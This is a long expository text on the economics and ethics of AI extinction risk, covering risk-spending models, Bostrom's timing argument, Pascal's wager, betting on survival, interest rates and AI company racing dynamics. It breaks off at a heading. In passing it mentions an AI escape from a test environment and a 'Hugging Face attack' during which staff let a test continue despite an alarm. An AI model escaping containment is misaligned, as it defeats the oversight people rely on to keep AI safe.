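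The expert panel put the risk of catastrophe at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The experts could be wrong about both numbers and still be right that speed increases the danger. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed on this, because society would have less time to adapt. But the comparison doesn't prove that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%, since the effect would depend on how governments slowed it, whether everyone complied, and what people did with the extra time.

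## How should an uncertain chance of extinction be weighed?

A government that can't tell a 1% risk of extinction from a 20% one still has to decide how much to spend on AI safety and whether to slow AI down. Economists and philosophers have tools for such choices, but the results depend at least as much on how people value wealth, long life and future generations as on the probability itself.

### What is it worth to remove a 1% risk?

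Economists usually start with expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $500 has an expected value of 50 cents, so someone who keeps buying such tickets for a dollar will lose about half of what they spend.

Governments use the same arithmetic to make safety decisions. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they judge whether a crash barrier is worth building. Figures like this come from how people trade money against small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

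The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied this figure to AI. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than annual US economic output per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output. The calculation counts only people alive now.

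The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so a programme that halved the risk would be worth half as much. The $10 million is an American figure, and people in poorer countries have less to spend on safety.

### How much should we spend?

Jones built a model to work out the best amount to spend on reducing the risk from AI. It assumes that AI arrives whatever anyone does, and that the danger comes once, after ten years. Without any spending, the risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it.

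On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of output in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different ones, letting the initial risk vary between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending on safety averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar in the main case buys about $3 worth of safety. If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the same dollar buys only 30 cents' worth, so it isn't worth spending.

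The least certain number in the model is how much spending would reduce the risk. In the United States, 15.8% of output is more than $4 trillion a year, and it is hard to see how researchers could use that much. But most of what Americans gave up in the pandemic was lost business, and the equivalent for AI would be slower progress. The model supports the claim that present spending is too low better than it supports any particular target.

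Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about nuclear war, pandemics and AI together in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without any appeal to the distant future.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked whether people should accept some risk of extinction in return for faster growth. Suppose AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everybody. The $10 million figure implies that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so it is worth taking. A 2% risk is as bad as losing 12%, so people should switch the AI off at once.

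As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so eventually they should stop running the AI. The right time to stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, they should run the AI for 40 years, which would leave them 55 times richer after taking a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster, so that wellbeing approaches a ceiling, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and the total risk would be 4%.

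Jones also considered a one-time danger, when people first switch the AI on. The table shows the largest risk worth taking. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| How fast extra money loses its value | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Unlimited wealth at once | Growth of 10% and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (no ceiling on wellbeing) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
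| Faster (a ceiling) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (a lower ceiling) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle row, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1%. A year of life today scores 6 and the ceiling is 7, so no amount of money can improve it by more than a sixth. If people would otherwise stay at 6 forever, they should accept a risk of up to 1 in 7, or 14%. But ordinary growth would slowly take them towards the ceiling anyway, which halves the limit to 7.1% in Jones's model.

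The last column is so much higher because the ceiling doesn't limit the value of extra years of life: a second century can be as good as the first. The argument for taking a large risk with AI therefore depends mainly on medical advances that extend life, and on whether AI is the only way to get them. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Jones's model to allow for growth from sources other than AI, and found that this weakens the case for accepting high risks.

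#### A much stricter limit

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set a far lower limit. In their main case, AI raises growth to 30% a year, people value a benefit 3% less for each year they wait for it, and money loses its value at a rate between those in the table's first two rows. The largest immediate risk of extinction worth accepting is then 0.28%. If money loses its value as slowly as in the first row, the limit rises to 45%.

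They also find that, in the case with the 45% limit, it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In an economy growing by 30% a year, that would leave people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been, so the sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds.

The 0.28% depends heavily on how much Growiec and Prettner assume a year of life is worth. They measure consumption against a bare minimum at which life is worth nothing, and their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. Using Jones's six and keeping the rest of their main case raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Someone who shares the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% would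 refuse to build advanced AI if the limit were 0.28%, but would go ahead if it were 16%.

All these models treat a 1% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of one person in every hundred. In both cases the expected number of deaths is about 82 million, and each person's own risk is 1%. Jones notes that many people feel the two are not equivalent. They have good reason to, because if one person in every hundred died, the survivors could have children and rebuild, while extinction would leave nobody to do so. Giving weight to this difference would lower every limit in the table.

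Growiec and Prettner also worry that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies may make the choice for everyone, and such people often seem unusually willing to take risks.

### What would waiting cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that better medicine might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence is therefore more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette. The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist.

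Suppose these people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, they might die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, which would give them about 1,400 more years. Launching an AI that has a probability *x* of killing everyone increases their life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

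The 97% figure compares launching immediately with never launching, and it counts only the average number of years. Hardly anyone would approve a drug that killed 97 in every 100 people and gave the other three 1,400 years each, but by this measure it would be better than no drug, because 3% of 1,400 is 42. Bostrom calls the model behind the figure simple and goes on to more realistic ones, in which each extra year is worth less than the one before and people can wait for AI to become safer.

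Delaying superintelligence is worthwhile as long as the risk falls fast enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. Suppose the risk is 50% and a year of research removes a tenth of it. The chance of success rises from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%. In Bostrom's model about 2.5% of people die each year, so the gain outweighs the deaths and waiting is better. If the risk starts at 20%, the same research raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%, which barely makes up for the deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of 9.4 years in the first case and about eight months in the second. If people discount future benefits by 3% a year, these delays rise to 11.3 years and 2.6 years.

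The model overstates the harm of a short delay. It uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, chosen because it gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the population a year, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. At that rate, someone facing the 20% risk should wait several years rather than eight months.

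Bostrom's usual advice is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He reasons that researchers can make safety progress fastest once they have the actual system to study. A breakthrough against ageing that didn't need superintelligence would change the advice, because people could then survive a much longer wait.

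#### Objections to the surgery comparison

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström points out in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom doesn't mention it. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have more to gain from hurrying than the young and healthy, so no single date suits everyone.

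Häggström also objects that the paper measures wellbeing and ignores most of what people want. Most people would probably think it was mad to ask what chance of everyone's death they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many care about their grandchildren's children, or simply don't want humanity to end.

One reader of the paper's forum version argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he meant the argument as only one part of a more complicated moral view. He added that governments spend far more on people alive today than on protecting distant generations. Another reader agreed, pointing out that people are having fewer children and care most about the family they already have.

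People care more about the living, but they may still care about those who come later, and even modest concern has a large effect. In Jones's spending model, giving future people roughly twice the weight of everyone alive today raises the best level of spending from 15.8% of output to 29.5%.

### How much do future generations add?

Bostrom's earlier work was about the people this paper leaves out. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, then 10 million billion people (10¹⁶) have yet to live. Häggström quotes Bostrom's conclusion from 2013 that reducing existential risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times a million lives. One millionth of a percentage point is 1 in 100 million, and that fraction of 10¹⁶ lives is 100 million.

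On this view, delay matters very little. Waiting up to ten million years would be worthwhile to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, because ten million years is 1% of a billion. The 2026 paper recommends haste largely because it leaves out these future people.

Concern for the future doesn't always favour caution. Jones found that if AI also doubled everyone's lifespan, putting more weight on the future could raise the acceptable risk of extinction above 90%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. But this assumes that lifespans would never improve without AI. If medicine would double them anyway 500 years later, rushing to build AI would bring only 500 extra years of longer lives, while extinction would still end humanity's entire future.

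#### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised the arguments for power-seeking and an intelligence explosion, thinks calculations like Bostrom's greatly overstate the value of preventing extinction. One of his reasons is background risk, the other dangers humanity will face later.

Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in every century, including this one. On average, it will survive four more centuries. Removing this century's risk completely would raise that average to five. If the risk were only 1% a century, removing this century's risk would raise the average from 99 centuries to 100. However high the risk is, making one century safe adds only one century on average, because later centuries remain as dangerous as before.

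For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting Bostrom's billion years, the average risk of extinction would have to be below about 1 in 540,000 a century.

The usual reply is that the present is unusually dangerous and the future will be safer. If the risk is 20% this century but only 1 in 10,000 in every later one, removing this century's risk adds about 2,000 centuries to humanity's expected future, compared with one if the risk stayed at 20%. This could be right. Growiec and Prettner suggest that natural disasters alone would leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years on average, so most of the danger comes from technology, and people might learn to manage it, perhaps with help from well-aligned AI. But anyone who relies on this reply needs evidence that the danger will fall by that much and stay low.

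Thorstad also argues that such calculations overestimate the number of future people. They tend to assume that humanity will fill whatever space it has, yet birth rates are falling almost everywhere. If each generation were three quarters the size of the last, all future generations together would be only three times as large as the present one, or about 25 billion people rather than 10 million billion. The population might not shrink forever, but nobody has good grounds for assuming it will stay at the maximum for a billion years.

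Both objections undermine the use of astronomical numbers to outweigh everything else, but neither makes the future worthless. If we count all lives equally, even 25 billion future people would make extinction about four times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for avoiding astronomical numbers. Such numbers would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and democratic governments can't adopt a policy like that.

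### Is this Pascal's wager?

People who distrust these arguments often compare them to Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist. A believer gains infinite happiness if God exists and loses only some worldly pleasures if not. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so belief has the higher expected value.

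The best-known reply to the wager is the many-gods objection. There might instead be a god who rewards honest doubters and punishes people who believe for the sake of a prize. Even if that god is unlikely, any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so the calculation supports doubt as well as belief.

Pascal's mugging is a version of Pascal's wager without infinities. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to give you a trillion happy years in return. Even if you give this a 1 in a billion chance of being true, handing over your wallet gains you an expected thousand happy years. If you choose a smaller probability, the stranger can promise more years. Reasoning that lets anyone take your money by naming a large enough number has gone wrong somewhere.

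#### Why a 5% risk is different

A 5% chance is slightly lower than the chance of tossing four heads in a row, which happens often. Few people would board a plane that had a 5% chance of crashing, and their refusal would not be a case of Pascal's wager. A 5% risk of extinction is important even if we count only the 8.2 billion people alive today, because it comes to 410 million expected deaths.

People may doubt that the risk is 5%, since the estimates come from judgement and not from counting past cases. That dispute about evidence is separate from the charge of Pascalian reasoning, which is about what to do once we have a probability. The many-gods objection also has little force here. We can imagine an AI that would save humanity only if we built it recklessly, just as we can imagine a god who rewards doubt, but researchers have specific reasons to expect careless development to be more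 dangerous.

The charge is stronger when aimed at a single action. Suppose someone claims that writing one letter to a politician would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. If we count only people alive today, the letter would save 0.008 of a life on average. If we count Bostrom's 10 million billion future people, it would save 10,000 lives, so writing it seems better than rescuing a thousand children from a fire. As in the mugging, the action seems better only because the assumed payoff is so large. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and the letter might just as easily annoy the politician and increase the risk.

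A small effect is not suspicious in itself. If 10,000 people helped a programme reduce the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.9%, each would have reduced it by one in ten million on average. Each person's share is tiny, but we could at least use evidence to argue about the effect of the whole programme. People vote in large elections on much the same basis.

### What should we do with tiny probabilities?

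Someone could accept the calculation and pay the mugger. This keeps the mathematics consistent, but remote possibilities would then always take priority over ordinary good deeds. For example, a hospital would have to close if someone described a valuable enough alternative use for its budget, even one that was very unlikely to work.

If we ignore any probability below some threshold, such as 1 in a million, the answer depends on how we describe the danger. A 1 in 100,000 risk is above the threshold, but if we divide it into a hundred separate ways of dying, each at 1 in 10 million, we would ignore all of them. The rule also fails when many people follow it. If a million laboratories each run an experiment with an independent 1 in 2 million chance of starting a deadly pandemic, every laboratory can ignore its own risk, but the chance that at least one experiment starts a pandemic is about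 39%.

Another approach puts a ceiling on how good an outcome can be, as Jones's models do with wealth. The mugger then can't keep raising the value of the offer. But a ceiling leads to strange choices about outcomes near it. Suppose the ceiling is 100 and a trillion good lives score 99.01. We would then prefer a certain trillion lives to a 99% chance of a trillion trillion, because that chance is worth at most 99. The value of saving a million people would also depend on how many others were already living happily elsewhere, perhaps in another galaxy, though that seems irrelevant.

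Philosophers have not found a rule that avoids all these drawbacks, but decisions about AI seldom depend on finding one. Under every approach, a 5% or 0.1% risk is large enough to count, and the approaches differ only on far smaller probabilities.

### What if we can't trust any probability?

People who would rather not multiply by a probability they consider a guess can still compare policies by asking how each would turn out in different circumstances. The scores below are invented, with 0 for extinction and 100 for the best future AI could bring.

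| Policy | If AI is easy to make safe | If AI is hard to make safe |
|---|---|---|
| Build it as fast as possible | 100 | 0 |
| Build it, but test it and be ready to stop | 90 | 30 |
| Never build it | 40 | 40 |

A strict rule of precaution is to choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome. In the table that means never building AI, because the result can't be worse than 40. The rule protects against disaster but leaves out what people might gain. Someone who followed it consistently would never cross a road. It is also harder to apply than it looks, because refusing to build AI has dangers too. The worst outcome of all might be a pandemic that AI could have stopped. A milder form of precaution only requires developers to show that a system is safe before they release it, as drug companies must.

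Another rule is to choose the policy that we would have least cause to regret. Building fast could leave us 40 points short of the best available choice if safety proves hard, and never building could leave us 60 short if safety proves easy. Testing is never more than 10 short, and it has the highest expected value whenever the chance that safety is easy is between about 17% and 75%, so we don't need to choose an exact probability within that range. The range would change with different scores, but policies that do fairly well in many circumstances are attractive because the experts disagree so much.

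#### Keeping options open

Testing has a high expected value partly because it lets people change their minds, a benefit economists call option value. Suppose a new AI system has a 95% chance of bringing a benefit worth 100 and a 5% chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000. The expected value of releasing it is 95 − 50, or 45, which is better than never releasing it. Now suppose a year of testing would catch a dangerous system 80% of the time, but would reduce the benefit to 90 because it comes later. The expected benefit falls to 85.5, but the expected loss falls from 50 to 10, leaving 75.5. Testing first is therefore much better than releasing the system immediately.

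Waiting helps most when a mistake can't be undone. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that it can be best to delay adopting a powerful technology if some of its harm is irreversible. Extinction is the extreme case of such harm. But delay does irreversible harm too, because people die while waiting for cures. Delay is also much less useful if nobody uses the time to learn, or if a less careful rival goes ahead.

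Bostrom favours speed but reaches a similar conclusion about testing. When nobody knows how dangerous a system is, the best plan is to release it soon if it keeps passing tests and hold it back if it keeps failing, without fixing a date in advance. In a model of this approach, testing usually led to a release within a few years, and in some versions it brought the release forward.

Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. That is hard when competitors are close behind. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff received an alarm but let the test continue.

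## Does it make sense to bet on AI going well?

Some people respond to the threat of extinction by arguing that we may as well bet on AI going well, whatever we think the odds are. They reason that if AI kills everyone, people who prepared for the worst will have gained nothing by it, but if AI goes well, people who planned for a long life will be glad they did.

The argument is clearest for a literal bet. Suppose two friends each stake $100 on whether AI will have killed everyone by 2050.

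| Choice | AI goes well | AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on survival | Win $100 | Nobody pays or collects |
| Bet on extinction | Lose $100 | Nobody pays or collects |

Betting on human survival leaves the bettor better off if humanity survives and no worse off if it goes extinct, so it is the right choice even for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 99%. Decision theorists call such an option dominant. Degrees, houses and pensions look similar, since they are useful only if humanity survives.

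The argument is sound only if the choice doesn't change the odds of disaster and would make no difference if disaster came. The friends' bet meets both conditions, but most important decisions fail at least one. Even when the argument is sound, it is only a guide to what to choose. Someone who is 99% sure of extinction should bet on survival but still has good reason to be frightened.

### Saving for a future that may not arrive

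Saving for retirement fails the second condition, because savers give something up before they know how things will turn out. If disaster comes, they would have been better off spending the money.

Call the value of spending the money now *C*, the value of having it later *B*, and the chance of disaster in between *p*. Saving pays when

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *C*.

The later benefit has to be about 11% larger than it would have to be without the risk if *p* = 10%, and ten times as large if *p* = 90%.

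The last column of the table shows how someone might divide $100 between the present and an equally long retirement. It assumes that every doubling of spending adds the same amount to their wellbeing, so the interest rate doesn't affect the split.

| Chance of disaster before retirement | Later value needed to justify giving up $1,000 now | Amount saved out of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $50 |
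| 10% | $1,111 | $47 |
| 50% | $2,000 | $33 |
| 90% | $10,000 | $9 |

A 10% risk of disaster hardly changes the case for saving for retirement. Even a high risk may not rule out saving, because investments grow. At 5% a year above inflation, $1,000 becomes about $4,300 in 30 years. If a dollar in retirement is worth as much to the saver as a dollar today, investing is better on average than spending now unless the chance of disaster is above about 77%.

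Savings might be useless even if AI doesn't cause extinction. Elon Musk has predicted that AI will create so much wealth that within a decade or two nobody will need to save for retirement. The blogger jefftk, in *Personal AI Planning*, reasons that if everyone ends up rich or dead, careful saving won't have achieved much. Personal choices have the largest effects if AI turns out no more transformative than the internet, so it makes sense to plan for that future.

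That is sensible advice about which future to plan for, but it also weakens the case for saving a lot. If there is a 10% chance of disaster and a 30% chance of riches for all, there is only a 60% chance that savings will be useful, so their later benefit has to be 67% larger than usual to justify saving. The main reason to keep saving is that people who save and then become rich will have missed only a few holidays, while those who don't save may be poor for decades if they grow old in an ordinary world. Schrager (2026), in *Musk is wrong about AI and retirement*, expects AI to make Americans richer but still tells them not to count on Musk's prediction.

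### Debt, careers and children

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI would very likely destroy everything of value if people built it soon without solving some extremely hard problems. Yet his *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* gives fairly conventional advice. It recommends that people save nearly as much as they otherwise would, partly because money might let them influence what happens. An American who needs the money early can usually empty a retirement account for a 10% penalty plus tax.

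Mowshowitz advises against large debts, apart from a mortgage. Someone who borrows money due in 2033 can spend more overall only by making no plans to repay it, and will be in serious trouble if 2033 is an ordinary year. Spending everything on pleasure also stops being fun after a few months, and catastrophe is usually further away than that even in very pessimistic forecasts.

Mowshowitz recommends staying flexible about careers and learning to use AI, because people have been bad at predicting which jobs it will replace. The essay's suggestion to learn to code shows how hard such predictions are, since AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories.

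Having children is different from saving, because much of the benefit comes along the way. A pension pays nothing to someone who dies before retirement, but a child's first ten years are worth something to the child and the parents whatever happens afterwards. Mowshowitz would rather exist for a while than never exist, so he recommends having children even if the world then ends. Some people worried about AI decide against it because they can't bear the thought of a child dying young. This disagreement is about what makes a life worth starting, so the formula for savings can't settle it.

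Fear of catastrophe has affected people's plans before. Mowshowitz recalls that RAND employees working on nuclear strategy didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to retire. That is only an anecdote, but the economist Joel Slemrod found in the 1980s that Americans had saved less when nuclear war seemed closer. Other things changed in those periods too, so fear may not have been the cause. The RAND employees who lived to retire had lost their bet, although it may have been reasonable when they made it.

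### Can bets show what people believe?

Economists often ask people who make alarming predictions to bet on them. A normal bet can't work for extinction, because a pessimist who won would be dead. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem by having the optimist pay first.

Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes a bet in which Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront. If misaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. The world counts as still going if there are "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth", according to Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet*.

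This bet is effectively a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, the rate needed to double $100 over 13 years. The borrower doesn't have to repay if everyone is dead, but that is true of every loan. So if Yudkowsky could have borrowed from a bank at 4% above inflation, the bank would have been the better choice whether he put the chance of doom at 1% or 99%.

Caplan's choice doesn't depend on how likely he thinks the world is to end, either. Shares returning 5% a year above inflation would have turned his $100 into about $189 by 2030, slightly less than the $200 he stands to receive from the bet, and both sums are worthless if the world ends. He also has to trust Yudkowsky to have the money in 2030.

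Larger stakes don't remove this problem. Greg Colbourn, who is also very worried about AI, accepted $250 from Caplan and agreed to repay $500 plus inflation by the same date. Colbourn then made a €10,000 bet that runs to the end of 2027. His opponent, writing in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, put the yearly risk of human extinction at 1 in 10 million and hoped to raise money for animal welfare. Colbourn thought advanced AI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. Their bet shows that they disagree, but not whether Colbourn's real estimate is 90% or 40%, because he could accept the same terms at either.

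People who disagree about extinction could learn more by betting on events that might come before it, such as another escape from a test environment or an AI that runs a chip factory, since both sides would probably still be alive when those bets were settled.

### What interest rates can tell us

A financial market combines the decisions of millions of savers, so it might be more informative than a bet between two people. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that real interest rates (what savers earn after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon.

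If savers expect a 10% chance of extinction over the next ten years, spread evenly, they expect about a 99% chance of surviving each year, because 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.9. Someone who would normally lend at 2% above inflation now needs about 3.1% to make up for the chance that nobody will be alive to spend the money. The risk adds about one percentage point to the annual return that savers demand.

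Optimism about AI should raise interest rates as well. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today. If every doubling of spending adds the same amount to wellbeing, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% a year raises the return savers demand by about eight percentage points. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow et al., 2023) uses standard financial theory to show that the prospect of either rapid AI-driven growth or existential catastrophe should push rates up.

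When the forum post came out, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. The post concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Real rates have risen since, but AI is only one possible reason. The American government paid about 2.5% above inflation on 30-year bonds during 2025, compared with slightly less than inflation in 2021. In between, central banks raised rates to fight inflation and governments borrowed heavily. Rates can move by more than two points for reasons like these, so nobody can pick out the one point that a 10% chance of doom should add.

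Interest rates are clearly too low for most of the money in the market to belong to people acting on a more extreme belief. If savers thought there was a 90% chance of extinction within ten years, they would put their chance of surviving each year at only 79% and demand a return of about 28%, far above actual rates.

#### Would investors correct the price?

Markets combine information well partly because people who spot a mistake can profit from correcting it. For example, an investor who thinks a company is about to fail can bet against its shares and collect when it does. But an investor who correctly foresees extinction can make money only if other investors become frightened first and interest rates rise while everyone is still alive. Nobody can collect on a bet after extinction, which makes it sensible to bet on survival but also makes market prices a poor guide to the risk of extinction.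 Mowshowitz thinks that counting on investors to notice the danger in time is a bad plan.

Pessimists could borrow heavily and spend, which would also push interest rates up, but banks limit how much they lend to anyone. Some pessimists might instead save more, hoping to fund safety research or to be in a stronger position if they survive.

The prediction about growth is also uncertain. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can mean new goods as well as more of the same ones. A person who expects ten times as many meals and shirts has little reason to save. But if AI might soon produce a treatment that adds 50 healthy years to a life, people might save as much as they can to afford it, which would push interest rates down.

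### When the choice changes the odds

So far we have assumed that the chance of disaster doesn't depend on what anyone chooses. One person's pension decisions won't make AI safer or more dangerous, but a company's decision about how fast to build AI might.

Suppose a company can build quickly or carefully. If AI goes well, building quickly is worth 100 and building carefully is worth 90, because the benefits come later. If AI kills everyone, both are worth 0. Building quickly is better in the first case and no worse in the second, but it can also make the second case more likely. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if the company hurries and 5% if it takes care. Hurrying then has an expected value of 80, and taking care has an expected value of 85.5. In this example, care is the better choice whenever it brings the risk below about 11%.

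The original argument goes wrong here because it compares the two choices within each column and leaves out how they affect which column we end up in. Ancient philosophers knew a similar mistake as the Lazy Argument. A sick man decides not to call a doctor, reasoning that if he is fated to recover, he will recover either way, and if he is fated to die, the doctor won't help. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that the man might be fated to recover *because* he calls the doctor.

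Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends on how developers train and test their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the image of AI as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. On this view, asking only whether AI's benefits are worth its risks leaves out the more useful question of how to build AI.

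Ordinary people can affect the odds a little too. Shares in an AI company could be very valuable if AI goes well, but Mowshowitz advises people who are worried about AI not to buy them if the company might be short of money, because their investment could help it build dangerous AI sooner. He makes an exception for most of the largest technology companies, which have so much cash that their share price hardly affects what they build. He also warns that people who take jobs in AI to make it safer usually end up making it more powerful.

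### Gambling on other people's behalf

A saver who misjudges the risk mostly harms themselves, but a company that builds dangerous AI endangers everyone. Jacob Coxon's complaint that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" was partly about this difference.

Companies can face this payoff asymmetry even without a risk of extinction. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a new AI system that has a 90% chance of earning it $500 billion and a 10% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. Counting everyone affected, the expected loss is $1.55 trillion. But the shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so they have an expected gain of $350 billion. Even if customers gained as much as the company did, society would still have an expected loss of $1.1 trillion. If the system caused extinction, the company would pay no damages because no court would be left to award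 them.

People accept some risks that others impose on them. Airliners fly over houses, for example, and a few crash. But governments set the safety rules, most people benefit from air travel in some way, and the airline has to compensate anyone it injures. Compensation is impossible after extinction, so nearly all the protection has to come from rules made beforehand.

Asking everyone for permission wouldn't work either. If all 8.2 billion people had a veto, one person could stop AI for everyone, including dying patients who would gladly take the risk. A public decision by an accountable government is a more realistic but still incomplete form of consent. American voters can remove a president who gambles badly with AI, but people in Brazil or Nigeria would share the danger without having a vote.

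Company executives have a weaker claim to decide for everyone, even when they sound cautious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A company in first place might benefit from rules that slow everyone down, and Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. This is a good reason for somebody other than the leading company to write the rules, even if the rules are a good idea.

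### If we don't build it, will someone else?

AI companies usually defend the gamble by saying that stopping would achieve little. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic has therefore tried to build carefully and succeed commercially, hoping that competitors would copy its safety work.

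This defence depends on how the careful company affects its rivals. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 12% if the company stayed out. If it joins and rivals copy its safety work, the risk might fall to 10%. If its products push rivals to hurry, the risk might rise to 15%. The company has the same good intentions in both cases, and outsiders can't easily tell which case they are in.

Every company can also say the same thing about the others. Imagine two companies competing for a prize worth 100. They split it equally if both race or both go slowly, but if only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both go slowly, 12% if one races and 20% if both do. The table shows how much the first company can expect to gain.

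| First company's choice | Second company goes slowly | Second company races |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 47.5 | 17.6 |
| Race | 70.4 | 40 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and expect 40, although each would expect 47.5 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The rest of the world faces a 20% risk instead of 5%. A chief executive in this position could sincerely want a limit on AI and still refuse to slow down alone.

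The dilemma weakens if the companies think racing is more dangerous. If the risk were 50% with one company racing and 60% with both, a company whose rival went slowly would expect 47.5 from going slowly too, but only 40 from racing. It would still race if it expected its rival to, because racing would then bring 20 and going slowly only 10. The companies would therefore need trustworthy information about each other more than they needed punishments.

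### The proposal for agreed limits

Support for such an agreement grew in 2026. Staff at AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter asking the American government to help build a way to slow the most advanced AI if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry said it led to the pauses in training that both companies later announced.

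On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents keeping people in control as the reason both to build AI and to limit it. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

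They suggested measuring AI's progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model is as uncertain about the next word as someone choosing among eight equally likely words, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki had published OpenAI's figures the week before, even though they showed competitors how far the company had got.

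The proposal leaves out most of what an agreement would need to change how companies behave. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed, or what would happen if one didn't. In the table above, a promise without checks leaves each company with the same reason to race.

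#### Kaplan's reply

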